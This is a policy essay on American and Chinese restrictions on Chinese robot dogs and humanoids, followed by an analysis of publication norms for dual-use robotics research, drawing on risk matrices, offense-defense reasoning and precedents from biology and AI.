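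The version that passed is a provision in the annual defence bill. It requires the Pentagon to begin the process of deciding on a nationwide ban, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). The House passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and the robot provision had little effect on their votes.

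Section 163 of the same bill would stop the Pentagon from buying or using humanoids from foreign adversaries. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) covers this ban, and *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026) calls it the GUARD Act too, but with a different full title. The section's heading on the tracking site Bill Sponsor mentions only humanoids, so robot dogs would apparently be restricted only through the 1260H list, which includes Unitree but not every Chinese manufacturer.

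The defence bill still seems to be unfinished. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July. In mid-October, AEI's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the two chambers' texts, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only House texts and no final compromise. The separate GUARD Act is still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*. In mid-November, Brest (2026) wrote in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* that Republicans had a couple of weeks to pass what they could before Democrats took over. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

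The FCC has already done most of what the GUARD Act was meant to do, and its action covers more countries. A law would still be harder to undo, because a later administration could withdraw the security finding behind the FCC's action more easily than it could get a statute repealed.

### Three different risks

A government might worry that its country's robots will help a foreign army, that foreign robots will spy on people or be disabled on command, or that it will come to depend on a rival's factories. The Chinese and American rules address different combinations of these worries.

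| Measure | Foreign military gain | Spying and sabotage | Dependence on a rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement No. 63 | Main stated aim | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Pentagon list | Partly, by denying sales to firms tied to China's military | Indirectly | Yes, in military supply |
| FCC bar | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| GUARD Act | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

In Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), Moolenaar justifies his bill by saying that Chinese robots contain backdoors for espionage, that subsidised prices could leave America dependent on China, and that Chinese firms use their revenue to develop weaponised robots.

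Some evidence supports the first reason. In 2025, security researchers reported that the Go1 came with an undocumented service that could give outsiders remote access. This shows that the risk is real, but not that China's government installed or used the service.

Robbins (2026) told a House subcommittee that Chinese firms shipped about 90 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025. Robbins spoke for an industry that would gain from a ban, but the figure fits what is known of Unitree's sales. Robbins also admits that the whole market was only in the low tens of thousands of robots, so American buyers could still switch suppliers fairly cheaply.

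The FCC bar is an odd response to spying, because it doesn't apply to any robot already on the American market. Companies can keep selling a Go2 with a security flaw but need conditional approval to sell a safer new model from Zurich. The bar makes more sense as a way to push manufacturers to build in the United States, which applicants for conditional approval are also asked to plan for.

### Why China acted

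A spokesperson for the commerce ministry said the controlled items have clear military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) adds that the ministry presents the rules as common international practice and a way to meet obligations such as non-proliferation. The ministry promises to approve applications that meet the requirements.

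The hardware thresholds support this explanation. An army scouting in winter wants a robot that works at −30°C, travels 15 kilometres and has a satellite link, but a household robot needs none of these features. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology, told the Associated Press that China wants to limit the transfer of sensitive dual-use technology to foreign militaries. The reference to non-proliferation is less convincing, because no well-known international agreement requires states to control robot dogs.

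Security explains the technology list less well. The list covers how a household humanoid talks to its owner, and bomb disposal does not seem to justify controls on that. Those entries seem intended more to keep Chinese know-how from foreign competitors.

The timing makes it plausible that Announcement No. 63 was retaliation. The FCC had barred new Chinese robots four months earlier, and Beijing had immediately accused the United States of protectionism. In June, Geopolitechs predicted that Beijing would respond in kind to further American restrictions. But China responded to the Pentagon list faster and targeted Americans openly. Two weeks after the list came out, it barred exports of dual-use items to ten American companies, including two drone makers, and excluded 46 from government purchases. Announcement No. 63 applies to every country without naming any, and Chinese officials first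 notified the governments with which they hold regular export control talks. A rule with this many technical limits also takes time to write, so officials may have started before the FCC acted.

Restricting robots would also be weak retaliation, because the United States had already shut out new models. Restricting joints would hurt American manufacturers more, but the joint rule is narrow. If Beijing had wanted to do the most commercial damage, it probably would not have exempted humanoids, where Chinese companies have nearly the whole market.

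The exemption also makes supply-chain leverage less likely as a main motive, but licensing can still provide that leverage. Officials can approve one country's orders quickly and delay another's, as China has done with its licences for rare-earth magnets, which are also used in robot motors. They can also add humanoids to the list later.

Security therefore seems to explain the hardware rule best, while protecting a commercial lead seems to explain much of the rest. Licensing decisions in 2027 should provide better evidence. The ministry's account will look sound if fire brigades in America and Europe get their B2s while armies are refused, but leverage will be the better explanation if approvals speed up and slow down with trade talks.

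Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, reports that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent after the news. That is a large drop for a rule that leaves out the company's humanoids and probably its cheapest robot dogs. Shareholders may have expected slow licensing or further controls, though a single day's low is weak evidence for either.

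### Armies and their own suppliers

Announcement No. 63 is most likely to affect countries that buy Chinese robots for their own forces. From December 29, exporters will need a licence to send more robots like the apparent B2s in the Emirati exercise. Beijing could still approve such sales, so the rule lets it choose which foreign armies get its better robots but doesn't necessarily reduce the number that do.

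The restrictions mainly affect the price the United States Army pays for robot dogs. The 1260H list removes a cheap supplier, but the FCC exempts federal purchases, and neither measure limits what the Army can do with a Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics. If the restrictions help American manufacturers grow, as their supporters hope, the Army could end up with more robot dogs than it otherwise would.

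The American measures could slow the Chinese army slightly if they cut Unitree's income, as Moolenaar's argument about revenue implies. But Unitree can still sell its existing models in the United States and any model in most other countries, and the Chinese government could replace lost sales with its own orders. Export licences don't restrain the Chinese army either, because Unitree doesn't need one to sell a robot within China, for example to a university with a defence licence.

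## Publication norms for robotics

Under export law, most researchers outside China can largely decide for themselves what to publish. In 2023 the Zurich group behind the racing drone Swift (Kaufmann and colleagues) withheld its full source code to guard against misuse, but published the reward formula, training settings, network architecture, pseudocode and race recordings. The group seems to have made this decision itself, since the University of Zurich's rules exempted the study from ethics review because it collected no health data.

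A publication norm is a shared expectation in a field about what researchers release, to whom and when. It can be a written rule, such as a conference's requirement to share data, or a habit, such as posting code with a paper. Robotics has a strong norm of openness but hardly any norm about misuse.

### Between open and secret

Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum from full release to secrecy. In between, researchers can remove the most harmful details, release the work in stages while they watch for misuse, give access only to vetted people, release a version with fewer functions, or attach a licence that forbids some uses. How well each option works depends on what researchers are releasing.

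| Option | Paper | Simulator | Trained weights | Complete flight program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove details | Leave out the tuned settings | Leave out measurements of a real drone | Hardly possible | Leave out the swarm module |
| Staged release | Results first, method later | Simple physics first | Slow policy first | Stabilisation first, route-following later |
| Vetted access | Show drafts to chosen groups | Approve each laboratory | Approve each laboratory | Approve each user |
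| Reduced functions | Doesn't apply | Limit the number of drones | Train with a low top speed | Block flight outside a set area |
| Restrictive licence | Little effect, since copyright doesn't cover ideas | Forbid military use | Forbid military use | Forbid military use |
| Not publishing | Others must rediscover the method | Others must build their own | Others must retrain | Others must write and test their own |

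Some of these options are weaker than they look. A block on flying outside a set area works only if users can't edit the program, because anyone with the source code can delete the block. Restricting access to vetted users fails once one of them leaks a copy.

Withholding trained weights also achieves less in robotics than in language modelling. Training a large language model can cost many millions of dollars, but training a walking policy takes only minutes on one graphics card. Someone with the code, the settings and a model of the robot can soon make new weights, so those three things are the parts worth protecting, if any are. Righetti and Boulanin expect this to change as researchers build large models that work on many kinds of robot and need less engineering to misuse.

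The Zurich group has combined vetted access with a restrictive licence. Agilicious is its complete software and hardware design for fast autonomous drones, and Swift's drone was based on it. The University of Zurich's *Agilicious* page calls the project "completely open-source and open-hardware", and the journalist Halfacree reported that the team planned to release it under the GNU General Public License 3, which lets people use a program for any purpose. But the university's *License for Academic Non-commercial Use* now limits the software to researchers the university has approved. They can't pass it to anyone else without permission, even another research group at their own institution. If the university ends the agreement, they must destroy their copies.

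The licence never mentions weapons or misuse, and the university may simply have wanted to protect the software's commercial value. A military academy doing non-commercial research could meet its wording, so keeping armies out depends on whoever reads the applications. The form, *Agilicious Request*, asks for an institution and an e-mail address, which reveal little about an applicant's intentions. Disputes go to the courts of Zurich, which is unlikely to deter a militia. Still, the arrangement prevents anonymous downloads, whereas anyone, including an armed group, can download Betaflight or ArduPilot anonymously.

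### How openness creates risk

Righetti and Boulanin mainly argue that open work lowers the barrier to building weapons, and that robotics has fewer other barriers than the fields with strict rules. Only a few well-resourced actors, most of them states, can build nuclear or biological weapons, but a mobile weapon made at home from open software and shop-bought parts is "within the reach of any motivated individual or group".

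Righetti and Boulanin describe two further risks. Attackers can tamper with open software that many robots share. In 2024 developers discovered an attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool distributed with Linux. Most users of the robot software ROS admit that they invest too little in security. Attackers could also poison the public datasets that robots learn from. Righetti and Boulanin see the security problem as more a matter of carelessness than of dual use, and the remedy is better maintenance rather than less publication.

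The likelihood of misuse depends partly on how mature the work is and how it is released. A paper behind a journal's paywall reaches fewer people than a public repository does, and a compiled library with a few fixed functions is harder to adapt than source code. Even experts can struggle to reuse code that nobody has tested or explained, so testing and documenting a release makes it more useful to a militia as well as to other scientists.

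To judge severity, they ask who or what the misuse would affect, how far the damage would spread, how long it would last, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. They want people with different interests to take part, because a company, a professor and someone living under drone attack will weigh the same release differently.

### Scoring three releases

Risk managers often combine likelihood and severity in a matrix. Righetti and Boulanin give an example that scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

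$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity}$$

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The key under their matrix lists 3 as low risk and 6 as both medium and high, which doesn't quite match the matrix. The scores below follow the matrix.

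A low risk may need no action. The researchers can reduce a higher risk, avoid it by not publishing, or transfer it by warning colleagues or a government. They should also weigh the risk against the benefits of release, which the matrix does not include.

Here are invented scores for three releases from three imaginary assessors, with likelihood first and severity second:

| Release | Relaxed assessor | Moderate assessor | Worried assessor |
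| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion paper | 1 × 1 = 1, low | 1 × 2 = 2, low | 2 × 2 = 4, medium |
| Trained walking policy with code | 1 × 2 = 2, low | 2 × 2 = 4, medium | 3 × 2 = 6, high |
| Ready-to-use swarm controller | 2 × 2 = 4, medium | 3 × 3 = 9, high | 3 × 3 = 9, high |

The moderate assessor gives the paper a low likelihood of misuse because someone would first have to turn it into working software. The policy released with code gets a higher rating because anyone with the right robot can install it. The swarm controller gets the highest because it would let one person direct many armed drones at once without further research.

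The assessors disagree most about the walking policy, and each has a reasonable case. They agree that severity is medium and differ only on likelihood. One thinks misuse is less likely because robot dogs already come with walking software, which few people with bad intentions would bother to replace. The other thinks it is more likely, noting that both armies in Ukraine adopted Betaflight because it was free and it worked. This difference is enough to move the release from "no action needed" to "consider not publishing".

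This is a general weakness of a three-by-three matrix. If a release scores 2 on both scales, changing either score by one step moves it into another band. The result is stable only in the corners where both scores are low or both are high, and in those cases people would probably agree without a matrix. Averaging two assessors' results doesn't help much either, because a 2 and a 6 average to 4, which is a medium risk even though neither assessor rated it as medium.

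Such scores can be unreliable, as an example from biology shows. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more harmful. The model rated every paper three times, each time with the criteria in a different order. The researchers measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and alpha for details about weaponisation was about 0.4. A newer model might be more consistent, but people with different interests would probably disagree more than these repeated ratings by one model did.

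The matrix works badly as a rule for turning a number into a decision, but it still helps assessors find out what they disagree about. If they differ only on whether anyone would replace a robot's factory software, for example, they can look for evidence on that point.

### The argument for withholding

A high score doesn't by itself justify secrecy, because it leaves out whether secrecy would work. A full argument for withholding a piece of work needs four premises:

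1. The work would help people who want to misuse it.
2. It would help them more than it helps those who defend against them.
3. They could not soon get the same thing in another way.
4. Withholding it would cost less than the harm it prevents.

The best framework for the first three premises comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), in which Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing AI research makes misuse more or less harmful. They deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so their framework can't settle the fourth premise.

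One argument is that a release most helps misusers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new idea helps strong laboratories that had not thought of it. Code helps weaker groups, because a strong laboratory could rewrite it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

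Islamic State could use finished drone software but would have struggled to write it. It probably fell far short of the skill needed to use code for a system as demanding as Swift. A well-funded military laboratory could write its own code for such a system, because the Swift paper gives it nearly everything it needs. Withholding Swift's code therefore has a modest effect, mainly on groups between these two, such as a small start-up that makes weapons or a student team.

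### Can anybody patch a drone attack?

Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how easily defenders can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers who favoured openness often borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw even if it had not been published.

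Physical systems can be harder than software to protect once a method of attack is published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key and one of its locks. The only complete remedy was to abandon master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also count drones as hard to defend against. A drone can approach an oil plant from many directions and strike it at many points, so no single barrier will stop it.

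The software reasoning doesn't hold in every case for robots, but it does hold for security flaws in the robots themselves, such as the undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1. A manufacturer can fix such a flaw with an update, at least on robots that connect to the internet, and publicity gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how the company Alias Robotics gave manufacturers 90 days before it published a flaw. Open Robotics adopted a disclosure policy for ROS 2 in 2020 but set no deadline, which puts less pressure on slow developers.

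The reasoning fails for new abilities. A paper on making robots climb stairs faster doesn't reveal a flaw that somebody can fix with an update. Defenders need nets, jammers or guns at every site they want to protect. Publication could still alert them to a danger, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning is redundant when the misuse is obvious. Defenders already know, for example, that a drone can carry a bomb.

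Publishing an attack can also help others detect it. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a program that writes fake news, partly so that others could build tools to recognise machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this helps much, because attackers can discard any text the detector would catch. The benefit is smaller still in robotics, because having a robot dog's walking policy does little to help a guard spot the robot.

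Defenders do gain in another way, because they can use the same robots. An interceptor drone needs agile flight as much as an attacking one, and a mine-clearing robot needs to cross rubble. When a terrorist targets an airport, the attacker and defender are fairly clear, and a ready-made swarm controller would help the terrorist more. When two armies both fly drones with Betaflight, published research helps each side attack and defend. Studying the software cannot show whether publication did harm in that case, because the answer depends on which army gained more and which one deserved to.

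A release plausibly favours attackers in terrorism and crime, but it is unclear whether it does in war. Shevlane and Dafoe are similarly cautious about AI in general. They think publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

### Would they get it anyway?

Misusers could soon get most research on walking robots elsewhere, because training code and even trained policies are already public. Withholding one more similar method would therefore deny an army very little.

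Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher should ignore the fact that somebody else will publish soon, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every group could excuse its own release by pointing to the others. They also warn against considering only the most capable misusers. A state may be able to rebuild a program that a militia can't, so the state's ability doesn't make the release harmless.

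Both replies are sound, but the one about the whole field depends on the field being able to act together. Legged-robot research is spread across universities and companies in the United States, Switzerland, China and elsewhere, and no organization can commit them all. Until one can, a group that withholds its work bears all the disadvantages of doing so and gets only a small part of the benefit. The question about the whole field is therefore more useful to people writing norms than to a doctoral student deciding whether to post her code.

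### What secrecy costs

The most immediate harm from sharing less code would be to reproducibility. In their survey, He and Xu found no independent replications, as they define the term, even though many groups share their code. If fewer did, other researchers would have even more trouble telling a real advance from a result that depended on a lucky choice of settings.

Secrecy would also hinder safety research, because outsiders find dangerous flaws more easily when they can read and run a robot's software. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets people see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account. A secret robotics laboratory might be better at keeping its work from militias, but nobody outside could check whether it was building something more dangerous.

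Ending the open sharing of research would hurt poorer institutions most. A rich laboratory can rebuild a withheld simulator, but a small university may have only one cheap robot and no engineer to spare. Vetted access reduces this harm but doesn't remove it, because reviewers will find it easier to trust a famous university than one they have never heard of. In the United States, withholding can also create legal work, since the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover source code that a group intends to keep private.

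Any publication norm also has to account for how poorly people predict the uses of research. Hickey, writing about large AI models, judges civilian and military purposes to be harder to tell apart for algorithms than for data or computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper, because later work may remove a weakness that makes today's version harmless. This advice is sensible, but following it requires even more foresight.

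In robotics, a publication norm based on how alarming a project looks would have restricted the wrong work. Armed forces have so far got more from cheap actuators and hobbyists' flight software than from champion-level drone racing. But an assessor in 2018 would surely have given Katz's thesis on Mini Cheetah's cheap motor unit a low risk score and worried far more about drone racing.

The four premises are most likely to all hold for a complete, tested program that does something no public program does and that a militia could run unmodified. A new swarm controller could fit that description, and its developers would have good reason to vet their users. A locomotion paper almost never fits it. A walking policy released with code usually doesn't either, because others have already released similar ones.

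### What biology and AI have tried

Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer than roboticists. In American policy, "dual use research of concern" means life-science research that people could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or national security. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), gives the full definition. American oversight is unsettled because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the most recent policy, and the office was still waiting for it in mid-2026.

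Journals provide a second check on dual-use research. According to *Science Editor*, the American Society for Microbiology's review forms include a box that referees can tick to alert the editor to such work, while *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ask authors to identify it themselves. Editors can then publish the paper unchanged, remove harmful details or add a commentary. About half of the leading life-science journals have a policy on dual-use research, compared with 22 percent of leading AI journals.

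The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, also screen submissions for danger. To test what gets through, Sharma and colleagues used keywords to pick out 2,361 of 52,713 bioRxiv papers, then had GPT-4.1 score the newest 1,000 of those. The model flagged 232. If the rest of the 2,361 were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 1 percent of the 52,713 papers.

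This doesn't show that the screening failed. The flags mean that a title or abstract touches on a sensitive subject, not that the paper would help someone make a weapon, and no large group of experts checked them. The screeners may have read the same papers and sensibly let them through. The study does show how much borderline material screeners have to judge. Publishers who met at the World Health Organization in September 2025 had similar complaints, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. They reported conflicting definitions, a shortage of expertise in new fields, and authors who can take a paper elsewhere.

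In biology, companies that make DNA to order also commonly check who their customers are and what they want the DNA for, so a dangerous paper is not enough on its own to cause harm. Robotics lacks this safeguard, because somebody who downloads a drone program can buy the drone in a shop.

The best-known experiment with delayed publication in AI is the release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released smaller versions first and the largest one that November. By then, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Their success shows that the delay couldn't keep the technology from a competent team. The delay did make less skilled people wait and gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse,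 but nobody can say how much harm this prevented.

AI conferences have asked authors to consider the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, but it replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. The AI and robotics track at IJCAI-ECAI, another large conference, allows an ethics statement but doesn't require one (*Call for Papers*). Authors can write such a statement just before the deadline without changing what they release. Writing one may teach some of them to consider misuse, but there is no good evidence that these statements have kept dangerous work from anyone.

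### A roadmap, and the rules in 2026

Righetti and Boulanin don't want robotics simply to copy these fields. They propose a roadmap with four parts:

- **Education.** Universities would teach misuse and security within ordinary robotics courses, for example while students design a robot, and not in a separate ethics class that seems unrelated to engineering.
- **Risk assessment.** Funders could require it, journals could review it as a scientific contribution, and professional societies could supply checklists and give awards for good examples.
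- **Moderated diffusion.** The field would agree on risk levels, much as biologists grade laboratories by safety level. Low-risk work would face no checks. High-risk code might require users to identify themselves and state their purpose, and main venues would refuse work in an "unacceptable" class. A committee would also record real cases of misuse.
- **Red lines.** Researchers and companies would decide which uses they reject and write them into licences, which would let them cut off or sue people who break the terms.

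Education and awards cost little, and a single university could start them right away, but they have the weakest link to any actual weapon. Moderated diffusion could keep a program from a militia, but it needs agreement across the field and somebody to run it. Righetti and Boulanin admit that it is sensitive, and that companies or governments could use safety as an excuse to close their research. A public record of misuse, listing which software turned up in which weapon, may be the most valuable measure. It would give evidence to assessors, who now have to guess how likely misuse is.

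The main venues have adopted almost none of these norms. arXiv, the server where most robotics papers first appear, moderates submissions, but for scholarly quality, format and subject. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that under arXiv's newest penalty, authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension.

The IEEE, the engineering society that publishes many of the field's journals, has rules on authorship, citation, honest data and originality (IEEE's *Ethical Requirements*). Papers on research with people or animals must also include a statement about ethics review. None of these rules would have required the Swift team to consider whether its work could be used in weapons.

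ICRA, the largest robotics conference, requires authors to disclose AI-generated content, but its author rules for 2027 don't mention dual use (ICRA's *Important Information on Technical Papers*). The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) requires a section on limitations. CoRL's *Instruction for Authors* defines these as assumptions, failures and other weaknesses of the results, so the section doesn't have to cover misuse of a robot that works as intended.

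Robotics: Science and Systems' *Call for Papers* for 2027 comes closest to addressing misuse, in its "Causing Harm" rule. The rule protects experiment participants, animals and the environment, but not people who might later be attacked with the robot. The same list of violations includes failing to release promised code or data. A team that promised to release a swarm controller, then had second thoughts after submitting its paper, could therefore be punished for withholding it. The organisers surely had broken promises in mind, not weapons, and they could fix this by adding a sentence that lets authors ask for an exemption.

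Conferences could do more to prevent misuse. ICRA already screens accepted papers for AI-generated content before publication (ICRA's *Final Paper Submission Instructions*), and it could check for potential misuse at the same stage. Judging misuse takes more expertise than spotting an invented citation, but only a few papers would need a close look. A harder problem is that the riskiest releases are finished programs, which conferences don't control. Betaflight and ArduPilot, for example, spread through public repositories and user forums without needing a programme committee's approval.
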